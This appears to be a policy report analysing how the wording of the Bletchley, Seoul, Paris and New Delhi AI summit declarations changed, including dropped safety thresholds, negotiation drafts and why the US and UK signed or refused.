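| Undertaking | Bletchley | Seoul, leaders | Seoul, ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
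| Thresholds for severe risk | Absent | Absent | Made: "plan to collaborate" on them, with proposals before Paris | Absent | Absent |
| Safety institutes and shared testing | Made in outline: an agenda including "tools for safety testing" | Repeated, with institutes added: "support" for efforts to create or expand them | Repeated, with more detail: "plan to share" evaluation datasets | Absent | Weakened: "recognize" a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
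| International scientific report | Absent by name, but "resolve to support" a research network | Absent | Made: "resolve" to advance future reports | Absent | Absent |
| Developers' responsibility for frontier models | Made: "a particularly strong responsibility" | Repeated: "the particular responsibility" | Repeated: "the particular responsibility" | Weakened: "note the voluntary commitments" | Weakened: "industry-led voluntary measures" |
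| Next meeting | Made: "look forward to meeting again in 2024" | Repeated: "our third gathering", in France | Repeated: the French summit as a deadline | Weakened: four events outside the series | Absent |

The statements on developers' responsibility and on the next meeting do not count as commitments under the coding rule. The first describe what governments expect of others, and the second use "look forward to", which is on the Toronto list of non-binding verbs. The table includes them because they show what signatories expected to follow from their cooperation.

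The easiest change to trace is in what governments expected of developers. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI had to ensure the safety of their systems, "including through systems for safety testing, through evaluations, and by other appropriate measures". The Seoul leaders extended this responsibility to organisations that deploy frontier AI, but did not say what it involved. In Paris, governments noted what companies had volunteered to do. In New Delhi, they recognised the importance of voluntary, industry-led measures, but did not say what the measures should achieve or mention any responsibility.

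Joint testing had begun outside the declarations. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, addressed it in a chair's statement, the AI Safety Summit's *Safety Testing* (2023). Six months later, the same ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul leaders' declaration. Its annex, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), acknowledges the chair's statement. The UK Government said the signatories' safety institutes would form a network to share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks and to monitor incidents.

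The Paris Statement may omit safety institutes partly because it had more signatories, and a country without an institute can hardly promise to share its test data. But the ministers in Seoul, who represented 27 countries, had allowed for this by writing "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", and the same words would have worked in Paris. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's institute, complained before the Paris summit that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing, and the final text has nothing on them either.

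Governments and scientists sometimes continued work that a declaration left out. Scientists went on with the international report, although the Paris and New Delhi declarations do not mention it. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, says that the hosts in Paris had sidelined the 100 scientists behind the report. Neither declaration names a next summit, but the series has continued.

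The New Delhi declaration does not name any earlier summit and refers only to "existing international and other initiatives". In Seoul, the leaders had said that they were building on Bletchley, and the ministers had acknowledged its achievements. In Paris, governments commended both the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the promises made at earlier summits, so it neither renews nor withdraws them.

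### What happened to the thresholds promise

A threshold here is a level of risk or capability at which a frontier model would be too dangerous to use without further safeguards. Agreeing on one is difficult because it forces governments to say in advance what they would find unacceptable. The ministers in Seoul planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They also stated "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, almost nine months away.

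The wording is weaker than it first appears. The ministers used "plan" for the work on thresholds but only "ambition" for the deadline, and they aimed for proposals to consider rather than an agreement. They specified the task and the date but named nobody to lead the work.

British government and press accounts made the ministers' statement sound firmer than it was. The UK Government announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds", although the ministers did not say that the thresholds would be shared. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that countries would collaborate to "set" thresholds, where the text says "identify". Computer Weekly reported in its headline that the countries would "set red lines", although its article noted that the statement lacked specificity. The British release correctly reported the "ambition of developing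 proposals" further down, but elsewhere it said that countries had committed to working with companies on safeguards, when the ministers had only acknowledged that this was necessary.

The Paris Statement, published by the AI Action Summit, neither discusses the thresholds nor gives a roadmap for developing them. Transformer's article *Leaked* had pointed out both omissions in the draft of 30 January 2025. Of the 27 countries that had planned in Seoul to develop thresholds, 21 signed the Paris Statement. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States did not. A year later, all of the 27 except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention thresholds either.

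Governments had thus dropped the task from their joint texts by the date they had set for it, without giving a reason there. Their promise to bring proposals to the next summit was partly a promise to discuss them there, and the Paris Statement mentions no such discussion. Officials could still have prepared proposals that never reached the summit, or left the work to their safety institutes.

At Seoul, 16 companies also promised to set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce the risk sufficiently. Donelan described a division of labour in which companies would decide when to hold back a model and countries would decide when a risk was severe. After Seoul, only the companies' part appeared in an outcome document, when governments in Paris noted the "voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits. Campos and Touzet write that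 the Paris programme did not include any follow-up with the companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks by then. This matters because companies can change the thresholds they set, and governments had not agreed a standard for judging those thresholds.

### What was new in Paris and New Delhi

The later summits also produced new initiatives, which the declarations describe in more detail than the old promises. The table shows how the signatories refer to each initiative and who would have to act on it.

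| Initiative | Summit | How the text refers to it | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator | Paris | "Founding members have launched" it | The founders |
| Observatory on the energy impact of AI | Paris | The discussion led to "welcoming" it | The International Energy Agency and its partners |
| Network of observatories on jobs | Paris | "recognize the need" for the knowledge it would provide | Nobody named |
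| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | New Delhi | "take note" | Nobody |
| Global AI Impact Commons, for reusing successful applications | New Delhi | "take note" | Those who choose to use it |
| Trusted AI Commons and its guidance note | New Delhi | "recognize the development of" it | Those who choose to use it |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | New Delhi | "take note" | Participating institutions |
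| Platform on AI for social empowerment | New Delhi | "take note of the development of" it | Those who choose to use it |
| Reskilling principles and workforce playbook | New Delhi | "take note" | Nobody |
| Principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI | New Delhi | "recognize" that they "would guide us" | The signatories, if they choose |
| Playbook on resilient AI infrastructure | New Delhi | "take note" | Nobody |

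Governments wanted the Paris summit to be a summit of action, and much of their statement reports what they had already done. They "have identified priorities", "launched concrete actions" and "have discussed" AI and energy. The coding rule does not count completed actions as commitments. The most substantial example is the platform for public interest AI. According to the statement, it will support open data, model development, audits and technical assistance, but signatories that are not founders have no duty to contribute.

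The observatories are bodies for collecting information. Nick Moës, who heads The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward", because his group had heard similar proposals in a consultation before the summit. Transformer's own article criticised the statement for going no further on energy and workers than setting up observatories. Governments do need data before they can limit AI's energy use or help people who lose their jobs, but the signatories did not say what they would do with the data or promise to supply any.

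In the New Delhi declaration, the principles on resilient and efficient AI come closest to binding the signatories, who wrote that these "would guide us", although they are described as voluntary in their title. The playbook on infrastructure is a "knowledge output", meaning a document for reference. The signatories referred to the "development" of the platform on social empowerment and the Trusted AI Commons, so both may still have been unfinished.

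None of the ten New Delhi items has a deadline, a budget or a duty to report back. Most of the earlier undertakings were similar, since no text in the series mentions a sum of money and only the ministers in Seoul set a date. Those ministers could at least expect questions about their proposals at the next summit, but the New Delhi signatories named no later meeting where anyone could ask about the charter or the networks.

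There is a reasonable case for voluntary initiatives. Abbott and colleagues don't consider more binding arrangements better in general, and say weaker ones may suit countries whose interests differ. A health ministry can use a shared collection of AI applications whether or not its government has promised to. If the materials are good, they may achieve more than the Bletchley resolution to sustain an "inclusive global dialogue". But their success will depend on how many people use them, and the declaration doesn't commit any government to use them.

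In Seoul, governments had already made firmer promises on access, skills and the use of AI, in the same ministerial statement that contained the work on thresholds, so they did not exchange promises on safety for promises on access.

| Subject | Seoul ministers, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | "committed to enhancing the availability" of resources for researchers | "recognize the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" |
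| Education and skills | "committed to promoting AI education" | "take note" of reskilling principles and a playbook |
| Use of AI in the economy | "intend to support the adoption of AI in key industrial sectors" | "take note" of a platform that encourages adoption |

Part of this difference comes from the type of document. The UK Government's copy of the Seoul leaders' declaration has no comparable promise on any of the three subjects. About 90 signatories would also find it harder to agree on a commitment than 28 would. But the verbs became weaker on access and skills as well as on safety, so a loss of interest in AI risk cannot be the whole explanation.

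## What do the drafts show about how the wording was settled?

Officials settled almost all of the wording of the Paris and New Delhi joint texts before their leaders met. The Paris Statement was nearly complete by 30 January 2025, eleven days before the summit opened. Officials corrected only spelling and grammar in the New Delhi Declaration after 10 February 2026, nine days before the leaders met. Word counts on the published texts therefore reflect earlier negotiations between officials rather than what leaders said to one another at the summits.

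The host's officials usually write a first draft and send it to the other delegations, which comment in meetings or in writing. If a government objects to a passage, the host can delete it, make it vaguer, or keep it and risk that government refusing to sign. Leaders or ministers then endorse the final text.

*Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026) describes how the wording was settled for a guidance note on AI governance, one of the papers behind the New Delhi Declaration. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian university IIT Madras, chaired the working group that wrote the note. The group started from a base document and revised it over several rounds of discussion. The base document borrowed principles from India's own AI governance guidelines, which a committee under Ravindran had also drafted. Twenty-two countries endorsed the note, and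 Ravindran says almost none would have if it had been prescriptive.

### The EU's approval procedure

Governments rarely publish their comments on drafts. The EU's papers give a partial view, because member governments must agree before the European Commission can endorse a summit text for the Union.

| Step | Paris Statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| First Council paper on the Commission's plans | 19 November 2024 | 15 January 2026 |
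| National officials discuss the matter | 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 | 22 January 2026, with a revised text on 10 February |
| Text for approval | 4 February | 13 February |
| Member governments' approval | Vote completed on 6 February | Ambassadors' agenda for 18 February |
| Leaders meet | 10 and 11 February | 19 February |
| Host publishes the text | 11 February | 21 February |

The Paris dates come from the Council of the European Union. On 2 December 2024, its members authorised the Commission to negotiate. The Commission then took successive drafts to a working party of national telecommunications officials, who also sent written comments. According to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), governments began voting by correspondence on 5 February. The Council's secretariat extended the vote twice, and it ended at 19:09 on 6 February with every delegation in favour.

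The Austrian parliament's register of EU papers records the first and last steps of the EU procedure for New Delhi. *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) is the entry for 15 January, and *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) shows that the ambassadors were to decide on another vote by correspondence. The procedure took about five weeks, compared with eleven for Paris. India may have consulted other governments, or the Commission informally, before January.

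These papers also contain reservations that are missing from the joint text. Italy voted for the Paris Statement but added a declaration to the Council's minutes saying it wanted to decide later whether to join the Public Interest AI Platform, because there were "not enough details about it available to date". Five days later Italy signed the statement, which announced that the founding members "have launched" that platform. The two positions are compatible, since Italy was not a founder.

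### One sentence in the last Paris drafts

The wording of the Paris Statement changed little at the end, as three versions show: the draft of 30 January that Transformer published, the version that the Council sent to member governments on 7 February, and the text that the French presidency released on 11 February. Only one sentence in the body differs, apart from the number of participants, which the drafters had left as "XX countries".

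| Version | Sentence on existing governance work |
|---|---|
| Transformer's draft, 30 January | "We take notes of efforts and discussions related to international fora" that examine AI governance |
| Council version, 7 February | "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" |
| Adopted text, 11 February | Same as on 30 January |

In the Council version, the participants claim to have done some work themselves, whereas in the other two they only acknowledge work that others are doing. The Council's secretariat described the 7 February version as having "a minor update in the title", so the text that governments voted on a day earlier presumably also contained the mapping sentence. EU governments therefore seem to have approved a sentence that is missing from the adopted text.

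A delegation outside the EU may have objected to the new sentence, and the hosts may have restored the old one in response. Alternatively, the Élysée may have published from an older file. Such a slip is plausible, because the AI Action Summit release also listed Estonia twice. The change does not affect the counts for risk, safety, the frontier, innovation or inclusion, but it adds one use of "note" and makes the text four words longer.

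The adopted text also adds two footnotes. One names the platform's nine founders, and the other ties "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that began in the early 2000s. Diplomats often add such a reference when delegations disagree about what a term means and prefer to rely on something they have already agreed. The footnote limiting the statement to civil uses is in the Council's copy of the AI Action Summit text but not in Transformer's, though Transformer may simply have omitted it when reproducing the text.

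The Commission told member governments that the 4 February version reflected their feedback. The 30 January draft was already so similar that most of that feedback must have been minor or incorporated earlier in January.

### Larger cuts before 30 January

MLex, a news service on regulation, reported on 4 February that the hosts had reduced their ambitions more than once and had scaled back the passages on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance (Hersey, 2025, *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*). The drafts also gave UN bodies more prominence and the OECD less. Since the text hardly changed after 30 January, these cuts probably came before then.

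Hersey describes the drafts without quoting the deleted passages, but a companion document may contain one of them. The AI Action Summit pledge on AI in the world of work quotes an opening that it attributes to the adopted declaration, but the quoted text is longer than the declaration's actual opening.

| Subject | Opening quoted in the pledge | Adopted statement |
|---|---|---|
| Digital divides | "close all digital divides" | "bridge digital divides" |
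| Human rights and the environment | Both among the aims to "protect" | Not in the opening, but both appear later |
| Social justice | "promote social justice" | Absent |
| Benefits of AI | "equitable access" for all people | Absent |
| G7 and G20 | "relying on" them | "Acknowledging" their work |

The pledge most likely quotes an earlier draft, and the quotation was not updated. This is an inference, since the pledge does not mention a draft. But the differences fit Hersey's account well and are too large to come from translation or careless copying. They also show that the drafters softened the text in two ways. They dropped social justice altogether, and they kept digital divides but weakened the verb. A count of the word "divides" would show whether the term had been removed, but not that the verb had been weakened.

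None of this shows who asked for the cuts. The United States reportedly wanted existential risk kept out, and the draft of 30 January, ten days after the Trump administration took office, doesn't mention it. Only an earlier draft could show whether the hosts had removed a reference to it, and they may never have included one. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", so officials working for her had little reason to mention them in a first draft.

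### Spelling corrections in New Delhi

The earliest version of the New Delhi text among the EU papers is the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February. It is marked "revised" in its cover note, so at least one earlier version existed. The Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), which followed three days later, has the same wording. Neither contains the words "risk", "safety", "frontier" or "inclusive", and both already include all ten voluntary initiatives.

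Officials were still correcting the English of the AI Impact Summit declaration after India released it, but they did not change its content. In February's drafts, governments would work "in complimentarily with" other initiatives and "work to fostering" a shared understanding. The copy in Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations, global organisations* (2026), from the day the declaration was published, has "complimentarity" but keeps "work to fostering". Both phrases are correct in the Indian foreign ministry's copy.

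India published the declaration on Saturday, the day after the summit ended. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reported the government's explanation that it wanted as many signatories as possible. Common Dreams quoted the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying on Friday that there was "huge consensus" and that "we are just trying to maximize the number". The drafts support this explanation, since the text had been ready for more than a week and India used the extra day to collect names.

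A more important change came between 20 January and 10 February, when "Safe" became "Secure" and "Inclusion" became "Access" in the names of two themes. Some publications still used the older names. Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), published the week before the summit, refers to the Safe and Trusted AI working group, as do Singh and Ravindran in June. The Carnegie Endowment still listed "inclusion" among the working groups in April.

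India's organisers probably changed the words only in the text that other governments had to sign. If they had simply come to prefer the new words, they would likely have renamed the groups as well. This suggests that another government objected, or that the hosts expected one to, but it does not show which government.

Press summaries are a poor guide to such changes in wording. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) says that a draft the EU was considering aimed to make AI "safe and trustworthy". Neither of the February drafts contains the word "safe", so MLex probably supplied it as a synonym for "secure". Hersey's paraphrases of the Paris drafts need the same caution.

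### From "AI Safety Commons" to "Trusted AI Commons"

The clearest report of a word lost in negotiation comes from DGA Group, a consultancy that advises companies on government policy. Its *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) says that the "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations. It adds that certain provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure", but does not name a source or the government that applied the pressure.

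Indian documents confirm the older name. The Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025) announced a preparatory meeting in Chennai on 9 December 2025. New Kerala's *India's AI Safety Push* (2025) quotes an official statement of the same day saying the meeting would look at ways to establish an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South". Two days later IIT Madras (2025) used the name again, for an "open, shared, collaborative ecosystem of resources". The declaration had "Trusted AI Commons" by 10 February, so the name changed within two months.

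The contents changed much less than the name. In December the organisers wanted shared datasets, benchmarks and governance resources. The declaration's description of the commons lists technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices, and also drops the word "governance". *India AI Summit*, from the Indian think tank CPPR, still describes the framework for the commons as a repository of "technical AI safety resources", including tools for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

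It is unclear who asked for the new name, or whether anyone did. DGA Group's account is plausible, because the word also disappeared from a section heading in the same text. But the organisers had been trying out other names too. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety* reports that Abhishek Singh, one of the summit's lead organisers, spoke before the summit of a "Trust Commons" to deal with bias, deepfakes and watermarks. The organisers could have arrived at "Trusted AI Commons" without outside pressure, especially since the working group already had "Trusted" in its name.

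Ravindran should be able to explain the change, since he heads the IIT Madras centre that hosted the December meeting and chaired the working group that produced the commons. In the interview, he says that the group argued over wording and mechanisms but "never about the actual substance". He also defends the choice of trust as the theme, saying it is broader than safety because people must be able to see that AI is safe. That could be a reason for the new name, but he does not present it as one. A chair might also say the same about a compromise that others had pressed on him.

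If the project had kept its old name, "safety" would have occurred once in the New Delhi text instead of not at all. The fall from six occurrences in Paris would then have a probability of 6 per cent under the binomial test instead of 1 per cent, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. The fall from 15 at Bletchley would remain significant, at about 0.2 per cent. The disappearance of "safety" after Paris is therefore a weaker finding than its decline over the whole series, because it depends on what the drafters called a single project.

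The guidance note may have gone through a similar change. In the week before the summit, Transformer described the working group's second product as a "global governance framework for AI". In the declaration, governments recognise only a "voluntary guidance note", without mentioning governance. Ravindran's account of the group's two products suggests that these are the same document, in which case the declaration gives it a much more modest name. Ravindran insists that it is "not a framework". Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Drafters who wanted an American signature would therefore have had a reason to avoid the phrase, though this does not prove that the United States asked them to.

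### Why the summits' debates are missing from the texts

The Paris drafters wrote about the summit as if it had already taken place. In the draft of 30 January, the participants "have discussed, at a Summit for the first time", questions of AI and energy. The sentence remained in the adopted text, where it reads like a report of the discussion, although it was a forecast based on the programme.

Even the host's own message was left out of the New Delhi declaration. DGA Group describes inclusivity as a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, but his government had been circulating a declaration without the word for over a week. Free Malaysia Today lists job losses and online abuse among the summit's most discussed subjects, but neither is in the declaration. According to DGA Group, people at side events often talked about chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss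 of control, although leaders rarely did so in public. By then, India could not have added any of these subjects without reopening negotiations with dozens of governments.

Ravindran argues that India had not sidelined safety, estimating that more than 60 per cent of the summit's events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". That category is too broad to show how much attention safety received, but he is right that a declaration drafted before the summit is poor evidence of what people discussed there.

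The countries at Bletchley agreed their declaration on the first of the summit's two days, so officials had probably settled that text in advance too. The EU papers cover Paris and New Delhi, so they cannot show what officials cut from the Bletchley text, or whether the unusually detailed safety section in the Seoul ministers' statement once contained firmer promises.

Negotiation also makes it harder to interpret a missing word than one that is present. If a word is in the text, every signatory was at least willing to accept it. If it is missing, perhaps nobody proposed it, or perhaps a single government objected. The chance of an objection grows with the number of governments. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of vetoing a particular word, independently of the others. The word's chance of surviving would be:

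- with 28 countries, as at Bletchley: 0.99²⁸ ≈ 75 per cent
- with 90 countries, as in New Delhi: 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

A contested word could therefore disappear between the two summits even if no government had changed its mind. The calculation overstates the effect in one respect, because a small country's objection rarely counts as much as one from the United States or China. Hosts can also keep a contested word and accept that a government won't sign. Transformer warned before the Paris summit that "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" might keep the United States from signing, and France left all three ideas in the statement. India was still seeking more signatories on the day it had planned to publish. Only drafts from before 10 February could show whether it had removed any words to get them.

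## What does a signature show about a government's priorities?

Wording can change from one summit declaration to the next because governments have changed their minds or because different governments took part. Both explanations are plausible, since the New Delhi declaration had about three times as many signatories as the Bletchley one. Considering only the signatories that endorsed every declaration being compared helps to separate the two.

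Of the 29 signatories originally listed at Bletchley, 22 also endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts, and nine endorsed all five. Those 22 therefore signed one text that mentions risk 18 times and another that never mentions it, so a change of signatories can't fully explain the difference. But their signatures don't show that any of them had come to care less about risk, because a government can sign a text that leaves out something it considers important.

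### The same governments, different texts

The table sorts the original Bletchley signatories by what they signed later. A dash means the government was not in the small group that agreed to the Seoul leaders' declaration.

| Signatories | Seoul, leaders | Seoul, ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
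| Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Netherlands, Rwanda, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil, China, Ireland | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nigeria | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Türkiye | – | Yes | No | No |

The panel of nine is small mainly because the leaders' declaration had only 11 signatories. Leaving that text out increases the panel to 19. New Zealand would be the 20th, but it was not at Bletchley and joined the Bletchley declaration only after Seoul.

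Late additions to the lists could change these figures slightly. The three latest additions to the AI Impact Summit list, Costa Rica, Guatemala and Colombia, were not at Bletchley, so they do not affect the figures. For Paris, HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64, four more than the official list used here. If Israel, the Philippines or Saudi Arabia were among the four, the panel of 22 would be larger. The United Kingdom and the United States were not among the four, according to the same article.

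At a summit, the members of a fixed panel negotiate with everyone else and then sign the same text, so newcomers can affect the wording. This does not happen in a survey, where a fixed panel works well because each person answers separately. The panel's 22 members made up three-quarters of the signatories at Bletchley, just over a third in Paris and less than a quarter in New Delhi. They could have wanted the same things throughout and still have had less influence on the wording each time.

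The panel is also made up of states, and their governments change. Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea all had new leaders by the New Delhi summit. The nine signatures are not nine independent decisions, because France, Germany and Italy also took part in the EU's decision to endorse the texts.

Signing a non-binding text costs little, while refusing may offend the host, so governments have a reason to sign even when they find the wording disappointing. A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a signature then reveals. Suppose a government that gives AI risk a high priority would sign a text without the word "risk" 90 per cent of the time, and a government that gives it a low priority would sign 95 per cent of the time. If both types are equally common, the probability that a signatory gives risk a low priority is:

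0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 per cent

The signature barely changes the probability that the government gives risk a high priority, which was 50 per cent beforehand. A refusal would raise it to 67 per cent (0.10 ÷ 0.15). In reality, governments can refuse for quite different reasons, so their explanations matter too. An absence from the list is harder to interpret than a public refusal, since a delegation may have stayed away or still been waiting for approval from its capital.

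### The United States

The United States signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts under President Biden. The Trump administration declined to sign the Paris text three weeks after taking office. Reuters reported that the administration gave no immediate explanation, and the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors in England and Wales, reported that it declined to give its reasons.

Vice-President Vance's speech to the summit is the best available guide to US priorities. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, he warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and said governments should put pro-growth policies before safety. He also told countries that cheap technology from authoritarian states would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to the German broadcaster DW.

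These remarks don't closely match particular sentences in the Paris Statement. The signatories did not call for regulation by name, and they wanted innovation to thrive. China's signature cannot have ruled out an American one either, because the same administration signed alongside China a year later. Vance's objection to regulation fits the passages on global governance best, especially the promise to set up a dialogue and a scientific panel through the United Nations.

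No American official seems to have explained publicly why the United States then signed in New Delhi. Brookings suggests that the United States may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation even though it rejects formal global governance. That is a reasonable inference from the text and from what American officials said at the summit, but the Paris Statement was also non-binding, so legal status alone doesn't explain why the United States signed only the New Delhi text. Other features of that text may have mattered more: it repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary, refers to national sovereignty and mentions no new international body.

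The two changes in the American record therefore probably have different causes. The administration changed between Seoul and Paris, so the refusal to sign in Paris is fairly good evidence of a new American position, even if its exact grounds are uncertain. The same administration was in office for Paris and New Delhi, but the text, the host and the diplomatic circumstances had changed.

### The United Kingdom

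Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris, but early in the afternoon of the summit's last day Downing Street would not comment on "live" discussions, according to LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025). Three hours later, it said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security, as reported in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

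Ministers kept to this explanation for months. Vallance (2025) gave the same two reasons in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the House of Lords, as did Twycross (2025) in a letter to another peer that July. The nearly identical wording shows that the government had an agreed line, but it adds little evidence for the explanation.

Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, gave slightly more detail in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025). She said that British officials had worked for wording that balanced opportunity with security but had failed to reach agreement on all parts of the declaration. She did not identify the disputed parts. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with.

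The New Delhi Declaration makes the official reasons harder to accept as a full explanation, because it should have failed the same tests.

| British objection in Paris | Paris Statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Too little practical clarity on global governance | Promises a global dialogue and a scientific panel, and wants to align existing efforts | Does not mention governance |
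| Harder questions about national security not sufficiently addressed | Mentions a risk to information integrity, but not national security | Mentions "security in AI systems", but not national security |

The New Delhi text is clearly the weaker of the two on governance, but the comparison is closer on security. British ministers could have welcomed the section on secure AI, since Twycross called security a vital part of the technology's future. But the British complaint was about the challenge AI poses to national security, which the declaration does not mention.

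A more charitable reading of the governance objection is that a government might prefer a text that leaves out international governance to one that promises to coordinate it without explaining how. This would explain why the United Kingdom accepted a text with nothing on governance, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to the objection on national security.

Another possibility is that the British government did not want to sign without the United States. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported speculation from Paris that it hoped to encourage further engagement with the United States. Downing Street denied any such motive, saying "This isn't about the US". UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners.

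The two governments made the same decision on all five texts, but that is weak evidence that one followed the other. Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia also signed at Bletchley, at the ministers' meeting in Seoul and in New Delhi, but not in Paris. Similar patterns are easy to find when each record has only one gap.

The British and American objections also seem to have differed. The Law Gazette wrote that the two governments refused "apparently for contrary reasons", with the British finding the text too vague. The British government signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, and Clark added one on AI's impact on the workforce. Britain is therefore unlikely to have objected to sustainability itself. If American influence mattered, it probably made refusal more attractive to a British government that already had its own objections.

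At the New Delhi summit, refusing to sign would have separated the United Kingdom from the United States and every other member of the G7. The British government had also said after Paris that it would take an active part in future summits. The UK Government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) gives its aims for New Delhi as growth, jobs and better public services, which suited a declaration about spreading AI. These are plausible reasons for signing, but the government does not appear to have said which of them, if any, led it to sign.

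### Did New Delhi drop words to win the American signature?

The United States refused to sign the Paris Statement, which uses the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "diversity" and "governance", but signed the New Delhi Declaration, which uses none of them. India may have left these words out so that the United States would sign, but the difference in wording doesn't prove it.

Before the Paris summit, Transformer warned that all of these ideas except governance could lead the United States to refuse to sign. This gives the inference some support. A warning made beforehand is better evidence than an explanation invented afterwards, although correctly predicting a refusal does not prove the reason for it.

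According to a news agency report carried by LBC, the United States had reportedly raised concerns about the wording, which was "said to include" references to sustainable and inclusive AI. The report does not make clear whether the Americans objected to those references.

The evidence differs from word to word.

| Word | Evidence that India dropped it for the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
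| governance | The American delegation publicly rejected "global governance of AI" | Other governments may have objected too |
| inclusive | India changed "Inclusion" to "Access" in the negotiated text but kept using the word elsewhere | Nobody has identified who asked for the change |
| sustainable | It was in the title of the text that the United States refused | Similar concerns about energy and natural resources stayed in |
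| diversity | Transformer named it as an obstacle | It was always rare, and the Bletchley text does not contain it either |

The case for a deliberate omission is strongest for "governance", because the American position was explicit. It is fairly good for "inclusive", which fits India's programme so well that its omission needs explaining. The case is poor for "diversity". The word occurs once in the Seoul leaders' text and twice each in the ministers' statement and the Paris text, so its absence from another short document could easily be accidental. In Paris, governments used it for languages and the variety of the AI industry, not for the diversity policies that the Trump administration opposed at home.

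The Paris and New Delhi texts also differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their signatories to show the effect of four words. The Paris Statement refers to human rights, gender equality, market concentration and several international organisations, none of which appear in the New Delhi text. Any of these could have put off the United States, as could the overall impression that the Paris text was written around international institutions, even if no single word was decisive.

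India had other possible reasons for choosing a narrower text, most obviously to attract more signatories. On the Friday the summit ended, India's IT minister said that more than 70 had signed and that he hoped to pass 80, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). A host with this aim would want to avoid wording that might trouble a large and varied group, of which the United States was only one member.

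Forty of the 92 names on the final list, including Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar, are not on the official Paris list. Some of these governments might also have objected to a passage on human rights. China had accepted such wording in Paris, so its signature did not depend on leaving it out. Because so many governments had joined since Paris, it would be wrong to attribute every omission to American pressure.

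Officials had already settled the wording before the delay in publishing the text, so the delay is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows how much India valued a long list of signatories, which suggests that it also valued one during the negotiations.

Another explanation is that the declaration reflects the host's interests. The Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026) presents the declaration as putting practical barriers first, such as the cost of computing power, unreliable internet and a shortage of trained workers. On this account, the question of who gets to participate in AI took priority over safety. That explains well why a host from the Global South wrote so much about access. But it makes the absence of the word "inclusive" more puzzling, since the word fits that theme so well.

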